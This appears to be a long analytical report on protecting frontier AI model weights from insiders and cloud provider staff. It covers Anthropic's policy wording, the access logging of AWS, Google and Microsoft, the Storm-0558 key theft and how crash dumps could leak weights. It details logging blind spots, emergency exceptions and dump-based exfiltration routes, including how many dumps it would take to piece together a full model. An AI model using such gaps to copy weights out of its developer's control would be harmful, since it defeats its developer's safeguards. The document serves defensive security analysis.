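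Access to the weights differs from access to the machines that hold them. A data centre technician, for example, may be able to reach a server without having permission to open any file on it. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of access to the weights, and even after asking around, he was not sure why the policy referred to access to the machines.

Karnofsky then said that he counted partner employees with physical but not authorised access as in scope, and that he had the impression Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. Habryka remained unconvinced, and thought that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. They now disagreed less about the wording than about whether such people could succeed,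 and outsiders have no public evidence to settle that question.

Another commenter raised a problem with defining insiders broadly. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account and using its permissions. If the policy counts a large share of technical staff as insiders and excludes them, it is harder to see how Anthropic can promise strong protection against criminals who take over those employees' accounts.

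### The policy wording since then

The exclusion that Clinton and Karnofsky relied on was six months old when Habryka wrote. Before May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's summary of the change. Version 2.2 removed the requirement that a state be involved, and Anthropic first put its ASL-3 protections into effect that same month.

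Habryka suggested adding an explicit exception for major cloud providers, replacing the word "insider", or defining it clearly. Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification or revision in the next version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect in February and moved detailed accounts of security into the new Risk Reports.

The Risk Report from the same month kept corporate espionage in scope and sophisticated insiders out of scope. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as "insiders" who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. This definition leaves unclear whether AWS or Google employees count as insiders. It also kept the reference to systems, which Karnofsky had been unable to explain. According to ai.rud.is, the August report left the same attackers out of scope.

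Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development activity in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. The AI search would help identify evidence of theft that people see but do not recognise. The plan covers Anthropic's internal development and does not mention logs held by cloud providers. GovAI, an AI governance research group, points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic presents the goals in its accompanying safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments.

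### RAND's five levels and where developers stand

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights gave the industry a common scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers a system should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
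| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Anthropic describes its protections by type of attacker, not by RAND security level. Its stated aim of stopping criminal groups and corporate spies is closest to SL3. But a key goal of SL3 is to reduce the risk from insiders, such as company employees, and Anthropic's aim excludes those with the most access.

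Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models could substitute for scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate AI research. It does not promise to reach that level alone. In August 2026 it said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders and states using new chains of unknown flaws, an assessment that puts the whole industry below the upper end of RAND's scale.

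Its recommendation also leaves room for developers to stop guarding their weights against espionage by competitors if all of them are subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime. Google, Amazon and Microsoft build their own AI models as well as hosting other companies'. If they joined such a regime, developers could leave the theft that Habryka described out of their security plans, even if a provider's staff could still physically carry it out.

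## How cloud providers record access by their own staff

A cloud provider's employees work beneath the layers that a developer can monitor. The developer therefore depends on what the provider forbids, records and shares to know whether one of those employees has copied its weights, even if its own policy counts them as insiders. AWS says its staff cannot access a customer's running machine. Google Cloud shows customers a log of some staff access and lets them require their own approval first. Microsoft lets customers approve or refuse some support work.

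Three claims about staff access are easy to confuse. The first is that staff cannot get in, which depends on how the provider built its machines. The second is that the provider logs staff access, although it could log everything its staff do and show customers none of those records. The third is that customers can check the log, which means that a developer can read the provider's records and compare them with its own.

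### AWS machines that staff cannot log in to

All of AWS's modern virtual machines run on Nitro, a platform of specialised hardware and software that AWS launched in 2017. According to AWS, no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or read customer data on its encrypted disks. This applies even to operators with the highest privileges, because AWS built the restriction into the platform.

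When a host needs maintenance, an AWS operator sends a command through a limited set of administrative interfaces. AWS's software checks the operator's identity and permissions and logs the command. None of these commands can return customer data. AWS does not describe any step where the customer approves this work, or any way for the customer to see the log.

This design makes some rare faults impossible to diagnose on the machine where they occur. If the customer asks, AWS tries to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware that holds no live workloads. Engineers can examine that hardware in ways that Nitro prevents on ordinary hosts, so a developer would be wise to run the test with random numbers instead of its real weights.

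AWS hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review Nitro's architecture in the last quarter of 2022. The review focused on specific claims about the security of Nitro's interfaces (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). NCC Group said the review covered the design of the administrative interfaces and the processes AWS uses to develop and manage them. The consultancy found no gaps in the design that would undermine AWS's claims, according to AWS vice-president Liguori in *Amazon Web Services Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute*.

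The review is good evidence that the design would keep staff out if AWS built and ran the machines as described. It did not test whether someone with physical possession of a server could defeat its hardware, which was Habryka's worry about Claude. Its result also does not extend to the managed services that AWS runs on top of Nitro, such as Bedrock. In slides for a conference on confidential computing, AWS (2026) said the review affirmed "all Nitro System security claims", which is broader than NCC Group's own description.

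AWS has since produced mathematical proofs about the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component that isolates virtual machines from one another. The proofs rule out several kinds of memory error, but AWS notes that the proofs assume the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) work correctly. An attack on the hardware would break that assumption.

AWS has also written its limits on operator access into its service terms. A developer could therefore hold AWS to them in a contract dispute, although it would first have to discover the breach. AWS's attestation lets a customer check only its own machine before releasing an encryption key to it. The customer still has to trust AWS's hardware, because AWS's components produce the measurement used in that check.

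AWS's promise about Nitro is also limited to memory, local storage and encrypted network disks. AWS does not mention S3, where a developer may keep its master copy of the weights. Other controls protect files in S3.

### Google's access log and approval requests

Access Transparency is Google Cloud's log of what Google's personnel do with customers' data. The ordinary audit logs record what the customer's own people do, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*. Access Transparency is on by default for every organisation that uses Google Cloud. Customers can also turn on Access Approval, which blocks Google's staff from accessing the data until the customer agrees.

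Suppose a model server cannot load its weights from a storage bucket, and the developer opens a support case. If the developer has turned on Access Approval and a Google engineer needs to look inside the bucket, Google sends a request to the developer's chosen approvers. The request names the bucket, the reason and when access would end, according to Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request*. It also gives the country where the engineer normally works and the country they are in at the time. Google signs the request cryptographically, so the developer can check that nobody has altered it.

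The approver can grant the request and choose an end date. If nobody responds, the engineer still has no access, and the request expires within 14 days, according to Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests*. Access ends when the approval expires or the reason for it no longer applies, such as when the support case closes.

After the engineer reads something in the bucket, Google adds an entry to the Access Transparency log. A developer without Access Approval would first learn of the access from this entry. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, the entry gives the time, the resource, the type of action and the reason. It also gives the engineer's employer, job family and country, but not their name. If the job title is "Support Agent", an AI agent accessed the data, and Google leaves the countries blank.

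An approval can cover much more than the developer expects. Approving access to a bucket also approves access to every file in it. Any Google employee whose reason and location match the approval may use it, not only the engineer who asked. A developer trying to fix one damaged file could therefore give several people access to a complete set of weights for as long as the approval lasts. Google Cloud says that approval gives staff no new permissions, so they must also have the necessary permissions inside Google.

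The log is also too coarse to identify theft reliably. An entry marked as a data read shows that the employee had permission to read customer data, but does not confirm that they read any. None of the listed fields gives the amount of data accessed, so an engineer who copied an entire weight file could leave much the same entry as one who checked only the start of it.

A developer can most easily check the reason for an access when itاasked for help, because the log entry includes its support case number. Google staff may also initiate access to investigate a fault, respond to an alert or look for abuse. Google does not share its ticket numbers for internal technical investigations, so the developer can see that someone had access and the general reason, but has no record to match the log entry against.

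Google's security teams have more information about staff access than the developer does. According to Google Cloud, software checks the company's internal access records in real time and alerts staff when an entry resembles a known threat. The security teams can also see the internal ticket, but the developer knows which files hold its most valuable model.

Google Cloud also warns customers not to turn on Access Approval for projects that need high availability and rapid support, such as one serving a popular AI model. Its usual service guarantees do not cover disruption caused by waiting for approval. A developer could keep its master copy of the weights in a project with Access Approval and serve users from another without it, but the serving project would still hold complete copies.

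A stricter option is for the developer to control the encryption key. With Key Access Justifications, Google states a reason each time it needs the customer's key. A developer that holds the key outside Google can keep its own record of these requests. Controlling the key helps protect stored weights, but not the decrypted copy in a running server's memory.

### Microsoft's Customer Lockbox

Customer Lockbox is Microsoft's approval system for support staff who need access to customers' data on Azure. It is free, but an administrator must turn it on for the whole organisation and the customer needs an Azure support plan (Miller, 2026, *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*). Miller, an independent analyst, points out that the support plan requirement could exclude companies that buy their Azure support from a third party.

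In the same example of a server that cannot load its weights, the developer would open a support ticket, and a Microsoft engineer would first try standard tools and the data the service generates about itself. If that failed, the engineer would ask an internal system for temporary extra permissions. Microsoft says this system checks how much access the engineer wants and how they signed in, and may also require a manager's approval.

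If the work requires direct access to customer data, Microsoft then emails the developer's approvers. They can open the original support ticket to see why the engineer is asking. The engineer gets access only if they approve within four days, and only for the period stated in the request. Microsoft can also start this process without a support ticket from the customer when it finds a problem itself.

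The developer therefore learns of the request before anyone sees its data, as it would with Google's Access Approval, but it has less to examine afterwards. Microsoft records the creation, approval, refusal or expiry of each request in the customer's logs, but its description of Lockbox doesn't mention a list of the files the engineer opened or the commands they ran. A developer could see that it had approved an engineer's access without learning from the Lockbox records that the engineer had copied the weights.

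Records of requests about particular resources go into the Azure activity log, so a developer loses them after 90 days unless it has saved its own copy.

### Emergencies, legal demands and services left out

Each provider's published rules determine whether a customer would be told about access by the provider's staff. For managed AI services, the table shows coverage of customers' data, which may not include model weights that another company supplied.

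| Situation | AWS Nitro | Google's log and approval system | Microsoft's Customer Lockbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | No exception stated | Google can approve its own request, but logs it | No request to the customer |
| Legal demand | No exception stated | Google can approve its own request; no log entry if the law forbids notice | No request to the customer |
| Low-level infrastructure work | AWS logs commands that cannot return customer data | No entry for Google's standard automated systems | No request when an engineer sees data by accident |
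| Accelerator machines | Covered | Covered | Virtual machines covered; accelerators not listed separately |
| Managed AI services | Separate controls for Bedrock | Vertex AI covered, with exceptions | Azure AI Services and OpenAI covered; Azure Machine Learning not listed |

According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, Google can approve its own access request during an urgent outage but must record that it did so. The developer then cannot veto the access, though it still has the record. This emergency exception matters because an employee who wanted to steal weights would have a reason to call the work urgent. Google turns off self-approval for some European workloads and for clouds in which a national partner company holds certain controls.

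Microsoft's exception covers major outages and investigations of security incidents or abuse. Lockbox sends no request in these cases, so the customer gets no Lockbox record. Microsoft says such events are rare and most do not require customer data. It also says that outside auditors validate its controls over staff access, but a developer could not learn from an audit report whether anyone had read a particular disk in a given week.

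If model weights were copied lawfully under a court order, the developer might never learn of the copy. Google's policy is to direct governments to the customer first. If Google still accesses the data because of a legal demand, it normally writes a log entry, unless the law forbids it from telling the customer. Microsoft does not send customers a Lockbox request for external legal demands.

Google's exception for automated systems is probably its broadest. Google's software constantly moves, copies and repairs data, and a log of every such action would be enormous. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, Google instead checks that each job comes from code that several people have reviewed. This makes it harder for one engineer to slip in a program that copies weights. But if such a program passed review, the customer's Access Transparency log would not record what it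 did.

Google's log also omits actions by staff who were given access through the customer's own permission settings. The ordinary audit logs record those actions, but only if the customer has turned on the relevant logs. If a developer gave a Google engineer permission to read its weights while the data-access log was off, neither log would record the reads.

Microsoft's accidental exposure exception covers engineers working on the platform itself. Microsoft gives the example of a network team that records traffic to find a fault and captures some customer data. It says this would rarely expose a meaningful amount of that data, and recommends that customers use their own encryption keys where the service allows it. A recording of a few packets would hold a tiny fraction of a terabyte of weights.

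### Coverage of accelerators and managed AI

AWS said in 2024 that none of its employees could access data that customers sent to an accelerator on a Nitro machine. AWSInsider (2024) quoted a list of covered hardware that included Amazon's own Trainium and Inferentia chips and several types of GPU machine. A promise limited to ordinary servers would not have covered model weights in use on these machines.

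Google Cloud's *Supported services* list for Access Transparency includes Cloud TPU, which rents out Google's AI chips, Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines, and Cloud Storage, with no exceptions for any of the three. Google Cloud's *Supported services* list for Access Approval includes the same three services.

Google's log of staff access covers less on its managed AI platform, which its documentation still calls Vertex AI. Google Cloud makes an exception for custom containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run) that answer requests using custom-trained models. A developer that served its own model this way could not count on the log to show staff access to the model. The exception would not apply if the developer ran the same container on a rented Compute Engine machine.

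Microsoft's list of services that support Lockbox includes virtual machines and Azure Storage, so Lockbox probably covers a developer that rents machines with GPUs. A June 2025 version of the list did not include Azure Machine Learning, the service on which customers train and run their own models. Miller's April 2026 review found that Lockbox still did not support every Azure service.

When a provider sells another company's model, it is unclear whether the model's developer counts as a customer for these controls. Lockbox covers OpenAI's models on Azure, but the organisation that rents the service, such as a bank, approves requests for access to its own data. Google's log likewise covers content the customer uploaded. Neither provider states in its public documentation that a developer would receive a request or a log entry if staff opened the weights it supplied. Anthropic is probably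 an ordinary tenant when it runs Claude on Azure, in which case it could turn on Lockbox for the storage it controls.

Nitro stops AWS staff from accessing a virtual machine through the host it runs on, but the machine's administrator can still log in. On Bedrock, that administrator works for AWS, so AWS had to remove the login tools separately when it built Mantle, Bedrock's newer inference engine.

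### Microsoft's "digital escorts"

Cloud providers can also control staff by having someone watch them work. In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported on a Microsoft programme that relied on this for US Defense Department systems. The case concerned military data, not model weights, and ProPublica did not report a theft. However, it tested whether a supervisor can recognise a harmful command, which would matter just as much for protecting weights.

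The Defense Department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, but many of Microsoft's engineers worked in China, India and Europe. Microsoft therefore used "digital escorts", US-based workers with security clearances. An engineer abroad briefly described a job, such as updating a firewall, and supplied the commands, which the escort copied and pasted into the government's cloud, according to ProPublica. The arrangement lasted nearly a decade and covered the most sensitive data below the classified level.

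Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience who earned barely more than the minimum wage, according to *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025). One said, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not notice if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful.

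An escort guarding weights would have the same difficulty, because the command to copy a disk for a backup can differ from the command to copy it for a thief only in the destination. To tell them apart, the escort would have to know which destinations belonged to the customer and whether anyone had planned a backup.

Microsoft replied that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems" and that the programme followed government requirements. It said escorts received training in protecting sensitive data and in the specific commands they used. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, said it checked their technical skills in interviews. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice-president who helped develop the programme, said audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk.

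Microsoft's statement about direct access may be accurate, but it covers only who typed the commands, not who chose them. Nair's point about logs is stronger, since an investigator could return to a suspicious command later, but they would still need to know what the script contained and who wrote it. The Defense Department, as the customer, was poorly placed to check because its own IT agency did not know about the escorts until ProPublica asked.

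Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement in documents it submitted for government approval. A security plan that ProPublica obtained in August 2025 did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China.

Within days of the first report, Microsoft said it would stop using China-based engineers on Defense Department systems. ProPublica then found that Microsoft's workers in China had also served other parts of the US government. ProPublica reported that in late August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" over a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security.

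In September the Pentagon tightened its rules for cloud providers. They may use foreign staff on its systems only from "non-adversarial countries", and escorts must be technically qualified in the system they supervise. According to ProPublica, providers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the engineer and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed. In December President Trump signed a defence bill that put the ban on engineers in China and other adversarial countries into law (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*).

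These rules protect the Pentagon's systems and do not automatically cover a developer that rents ordinary commercial machines. But the logs they require are more detailed than the records AI developers can get as customers. Google's log omits the employee's name and the exact command, while Lockbox's records cover the request and the decision. A developer's approver is also somewhat like an escort, because the approver can read why an engineer wants access but cannot inspect each command before it runs.

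It is unclear how common escorts are at other cloud providers. AWS and Google Cloud declined to comment on the record when ProPublica asked whether they used escorts, and Oracle did not respond.

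## The 2023 Microsoft key theft and the crash dump theory

Google's and Microsoft's approval systems apply when staff go to a customer's data. A crash dump, a file holding the memory of a failed program or machine, can instead carry data to the systems staff use to diagnose faults. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that Chinese hackers had probably taken one of its signing keys from a crash dump and used it to read US officials' email. Six months later it admitted that it had not found a dump containing the key. The theft did not involve model weights, but weights also sit in the memory of running machines, so a dump can copy them too.

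### An old key that opened government mailboxes

A person who signs in to Microsoft's email service gets a token, a piece of data that proves who they are for the rest of the session. Microsoft's identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the email service checks the signature. Someone who has the key can therefore forge tokens and open mailboxes without a password.

Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, began doing this in May 2023 with a key Microsoft created in 2016. The fullest account of the case is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

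By 2023 the key should have been out of use. Microsoft rarely replaced keys of this type and did so by hand. In 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after the process led to a major cloud outage. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but put this off, and it had no automatic alert for active keys that old.

The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com. In 2018 Microsoft began listing its consumer and business keys at one shared address for applications that serve both kinds of customer. Its mail system developers adopted the shared list in 2022 and wrongly assumed that a software library would check which kind of key had signed a token, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). The mail systems therefore accepted requests for business and government email with tokens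 signed with a consumer key.

With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could have opened essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, but it chose 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets to lower its risk of detection. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

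### How the State Department noticed

On 15 June 2023, security staff at the State Department noticed unusual access to its email. The next day, their custom alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert searched MailItemsAccessed, a log that records when someone opens messages in a mailbox. The department had this log only because it paid for a premium licence. The activity could have been normal, and the alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

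Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or taken over devices. On 26 June it found that their tokens were signed with the 2016 key, although its identity system had not issued them. After revoking the key, Microsoft knew that any further attempt to use it came from the intruders, which helped it identify whose accounts they had opened.

The Commerce Department had a much harder time. Microsoft told the department on 23 June that it was a victim, and then switched on the premium log. Commerce had not previously had the licence for that log, so Microsoft had never collected the earlier entries and neither could review them. Microsoft said that some of its information came from internal logs, and it gave Commerce only parts of the records the department requested. Microsoft first dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed the first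 access on 6 June.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recreated the theft of emails and concluded that the intruders must have left entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Any customer with this log therefore had evidence of the theft, but the Board heard that few organisations analysed the very large log in detail. The State Department's staff had three years' experience of unusual mailbox access when they designed their alerts.

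### Microsoft's crash dump account

Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key, ranging from an insider who stole it when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. On 6 September 2023, Microsoft announced that its technical investigation had concluded, and gave the following explanation.

The system that signs consumer tokens crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump. Microsoft's software should have removed the key from the file, but a race condition, an error that depends on which of two operations finishes first, left it in. Microsoft's scanners also failed to detect it. Engineers moved the file from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. Storm-0558 later took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft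 had no log of the group copying the file, but called this "the most probable mechanism" for the theft.

According to the Board, the engineer whose account the group compromised worked for Affirmed Networks, a telecoms software company that Microsoft bought in April 2020. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase, and that Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials that worked on the same device. Between April and August 2021, the group used this access to look for documents on how Microsoft manages Azure and checks identities. Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this intrusion to the key theft, but thinks a connection is likely, mainly because it knows of no other time when the group was in its network.

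### The March 2024 correction

On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction above its original post, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It said the race condition could have affected whether a dump left the signing environment, but not whether the dump contained the key. Microsoft had originally described moving the dump as consistent with its standard debugging process. In the correction, it said only that its rules had not prohibited this in 2021 but did in 2024.

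Microsoft did not withdraw its statements about the April 2021 crash or the engineer's account, but it lacked evidence that the crash dump that would connect them ever contained the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that errors had let the key leave the signing environment and that Storm-0558 had then accessed it in a debugging environment. However, the Board reported that soon after the September post, Microsoft had decided that the dump theory was no more probable than the others. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

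Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate, but corrected it only after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. Microsoft had earlier called the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because Microsoft did not know how the group had got in and so could not know whether it had fixed the weakness. The group might also have taken other keys.

At a congressional hearing in June 2024, Representative Clay Higgins asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, why the correction had taken so long. Smith said his team had told him that the hypothesis had changed, but that the change gave no one anything useful to act on, according to TechTarget's *Congress grills Microsoft president over security failures*. Higgins did not accept this answer, and Smith said he had raised the same objection inside the company. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat,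 said that "we still do not know" how the group got the key, according to the transcript in Miller (2024), *House Committee Hearing to Assess Microsoft's Cybersecurity Shortfalls*. The public summary of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), an update on its security programme, describes new hardware protection for keys but does not explain the theft further.

A similar delay would matter just as much to an AI developer. If its cloud provider wrongly blamed a crash dump for the theft of model weights, the developer might tighten its rules on dumps and leave open the route the thief used.

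### The missing logs

Investigators lacked several different records, and only some of them had ever existed.

| Missing record | Why investigators did not have it |
|---|---|
| Storm-0558 copying a dump or key from Microsoft | Microsoft cited its log retention policies |
| Earlier mailbox reads at victims without the premium licence | Microsoft had not collected them |
| Any mailbox access before mid-May 2023 | Standard logs went back only 30 days |
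| A check of each token against a list of those Microsoft had issued | Microsoft's system accepted tokens without one |
| Links between tokens that came from the same sign-in | Microsoft did not include them in customers' logs |

The 30-day limit makes even the start date of the intrusion uncertain. Microsoft dated it to 15 May, 31 days before the State Department noticed anything. The Board heard that the intruders might have begun earlier, in a period for which logs no longer existed.

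The gap in the 2021 records is more serious. The group's access to the engineer's account ended in August 2021, about 22 months before Microsoft learned that someone had the key. During that time Microsoft had no obvious reason to save the logs, since it believed the dump was clean. Without the logs, it could neither confirm its theory nor rule it out.

Microsoft later decided to keep security audit logs from its identity systems for two years, according to a company statement quoted by TechTarget. On 26 June 2023, logs kept for exactly two years would have gone back only to 26 June 2021, missing the first half of the 2021 break-in. Microsoft says the logs cover the whole life of its current signing keys, so they would go back further if a key had been in use for longer than two years. But under the dump theory, the group took the key from a debugging environment, so investigators would also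 need to know who had opened files there.

A provider can detect this sort of theft without old logs by checking each token against a list of those it has issued. A forged token fails the check however the thief got the key. The Board found that Google had redesigned its identity system to make this check where possible, after the same group or a related one broke into Google in 2009. There is no similar check for stolen weights, because a thief can run them on a private machine without presenting anything to the developer or the provider.

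### From the crash to the debugging environment

Whether or not Storm-0558 got the key from a crash dump, Microsoft's account shows how a dump can carry a secret from a well-guarded machine to a less guarded one. More people can usually open the file as it moves.

The operating system usually makes the dump when the failure occurs. AWS says it contains an image of the crashed process's memory, the processor's registers and other information that helps to find the cause. Many Linux systems save these files with a program called systemd-coredump. The security company Qualys (2025) reports that, by default, only the machine's administrator account can open them. On a machine that a developer rents, the developer's own administrators normally control that account.

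That restriction depends on the crash-handling program working correctly. In May 2025 Qualys disclosed flaws in systemd-coredump and in Apport, the equivalent program on Ubuntu. Both flaws were race conditions that could let an ordinary user read the dump of a program running with higher privileges. In a demonstration, Qualys recovered password hashes, scrambled versions of passwords that an attacker can try to guess, from the dump of a program that checks passwords. The Apport flaw affected every Ubuntu release since 2016.

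*Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available* (Galland, 2025) reported a severity score of 4.7 out of 10, because the attack was complex and required existing access to the machine. Ubuntu released fixes. Qualys also suggested turning off dumps for the affected kind of program as a temporary fix, though engineers would then lose information they need after a crash. A model server does not normally run as that kind of program, so these flaws would probably not have exposed its dump, but they could still have exposed passwords that helped an intruder take over the machine.

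After making a dump, a company may redact it, which means removing secrets before anyone else sees the file. The redaction software must be able to locate or recognize each secret, and it needs permission to read everything. In Microsoft's first account, the race condition made this step fail. A credential scanner may then search the file for anything the redaction missed, typically by looking for known formats such as the markers around a cryptographic key. Microsoft said in its correction that it had found limitations in its own scanning.

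Moving the crash dump mainly changes who can open it. Microsoft restricted its production network to staff with background checks, separate accounts and secure workstations, and it blocked email and web browsing there. Its corporate network allowed both because engineers need them for ordinary work, although Microsoft knew they gave attackers more ways in. Once a dump is in a debugging environment on such a network, anyone with access to that environment may be able to open it, including an intruder using an engineer's account. An engineer might also copy it to a laptop or send it to another company for help, and each copy would need its own protection.

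Deleting the dump gives a thief less time to find it, but can also remove evidence. Microsoft's post does not give a deletion date for the April 2021 dump, so it is unclear whether Microsoft examined that file and found no key, or no longer had the file to examine. A company could avoid some of this uncertainty by keeping a small permanent record of each dump, with the file's digital fingerprint, its size, what the scanner found, and everyone who opened it.

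### Dumps from the program, the machine, the host and the accelerator

A frontier model runs on several layers of hardware and software, and a failure in any of them can produce a dump. The table covers the case where a developer rents the machine and runs the model server itself.

| What failed | Who controls the dump at first | Weights it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| The model server | Developer | Any in the program's main memory |
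| The guest machine | Developer | Any in the virtual machine's main memory |
| The provider's host | Provider | Any customer memory that the host can read |
| An accelerator | Developer | That accelerator's share of the model |

If the model server crashes while loading weights through main memory, a large part of the model could end up in the dump. If it crashes after loading, the amount depends on whether the server keeps a copy of the weights in main memory.

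The guest machine is the whole virtual machine, including its operating system. A customer has to set up the operating system before it will save a dump, according to AWS's *Send a diagnostic interrupt to debug an unreachable Amazon EC2 instance*. On Amazon's version of Linux, this includes reserving memory for a second, smaller operating system that takes over when the first one fails. If a machine stops responding, the customer can ask AWS to trigger a dump. AWS's hypervisor then sends a signal, and the guest's operating system responds by starting the dump, which produces a file that belongs to the customer.

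A dump of the provider's host is the only one of the four that could include a customer's memory without any action by the customer's software. The developer's tools inside the virtual machine would not record the dump. On AWS's Nitro hosts, a dump that contained customers' memory and was readable by staff would break AWS's promise that nobody can read that memory. On other hosts, the developer would depend on how the provider had designed its crash handling. Confidential computing would keep the guest's memory encrypted in a host dump. Microsoft has since moved its consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which would protect its keys from a host dump but would not by themselves stop the guest's operating system from saving the keys in readable form.

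When the provider runs the model server, as AWS does for Claude on Bedrock, it controls all four kinds of dump. Anthropic would have to ask AWS whether dumps were enabled and where the files went.

### NVIDIA's settings for accelerator dumps

NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* describes what a dump of one of its GPUs contains. These dumps are off by default. If a developer turns them on and leaves the other settings unchanged, they include every region of memory that the dump software can access, so the file would normally contain the weights.

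A developer can exclude the accelerator's memory from a crash dump and keep only the details needed to find many faults, or record the error without making a dump. vLLM is open-source software that many companies use to serve models. Its *CUDA Core Dump* (2025) recommends GPU dumps for finding memory errors. The example settings in its *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* leave out the memory contents. An engineer who copied those settings would get a much smaller file without most of the weights.

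Excluding GPU memory from a crash dump may not protect the server's passwords and keys. NVIDIA and vLLM both note that turning on GPU dumps also makes the CPU produce a dump by default. The CPU dump can contain the credentials that the model server uses to fetch its weights, even if the GPU dump contains no weights. A developer therefore has to decide how to handle both files.

Who controls the dump settings also matters. NVIDIA's software gives permanent priority to the settings in place when it starts, so the model server cannot change them later. A developer renting a machine can therefore fix safe settings in advance and restrict who may change them, but on a managed service the provider starts the server and can choose its own settings.

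A GPU dump normally stops the program that failed, so the developer should notice an interruption. NVIDIA has an option to keep the program running, but the vLLM project advises against it after finding that it could hide memory errors. NVIDIA also lets a program run its own task whenever a dump begins or ends. A developer could use this to send an alert with the time and the machine's name to its central log, so a record would remain even if the dump file was later deleted.

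These settings apply to NVIDIA's GPUs. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips use different software, so a developer that runs the same model on all three would need to check each separately.

### What a dump of one accelerator would give a thief

If a server divides a one-terabyte model equally among eight accelerators, each holds 125 gigabytes of weights. At one byte per weight, a full dump of one accelerator would contain about 125 billion weights, along with temporary data such as parts of users' conversations.

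An eighth of the model will not run on its own. Depending on how the server divides the work, that eighth may be a slice of every layer or all of a few layers. But a thief could combine dumps from different days, because the weights do not change while a developer serves the same version of a model. They could also combine dumps from different groups of accelerators if every group divides the model in the same way.

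If each crash affected one of the eight positions at random, a thief would need about 22 dumps on average to get all eight parts (8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/8) = 21.7). The first dump always provides a new part, but once only one part is missing, each dump has a one in eight chance of containing it. The 22 dumps would take up about 2.7 terabytes. A company that deleted dumps after a few days would make it much harder to collect all eight parts.

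The thief might not need so many crashes. NVIDIA offers an option to limit a dump to the parts of a program that hit an error, which suggests that a dump can otherwise cover more than the failed accelerator. If one program ran all eight accelerators, a single failure might produce a copy of the whole model.

Each part would also leave a network faster than the full model. At the 100-megabit limit used in the earlier example, 125 gigabytes takes less than three hours, while the full model takes about 22. A limit on data leaving the developer's network might not slow the first move if the debugging environment is inside that network.

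A common type of decryption key has 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The weights in the accelerator dump would take up nearly four billion times as much space. If the key unlocked a stored copy of the model, a thief who already had the encrypted files could use it to read the full terabyte. A dump containing the key could be too small to attract attention.

The key will be in the dump only if the model server decrypts the files itself. When a storage service such as Amazon's S3 decrypts them, the server never needs the key, but its memory would still hold the credentials it uses to request the files. Those credentials might expire within hours, which would make an old dump much less useful to a thief. The 2016 Microsoft key was valuable partly because it still worked after seven years.

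### Recognising weights in a dump

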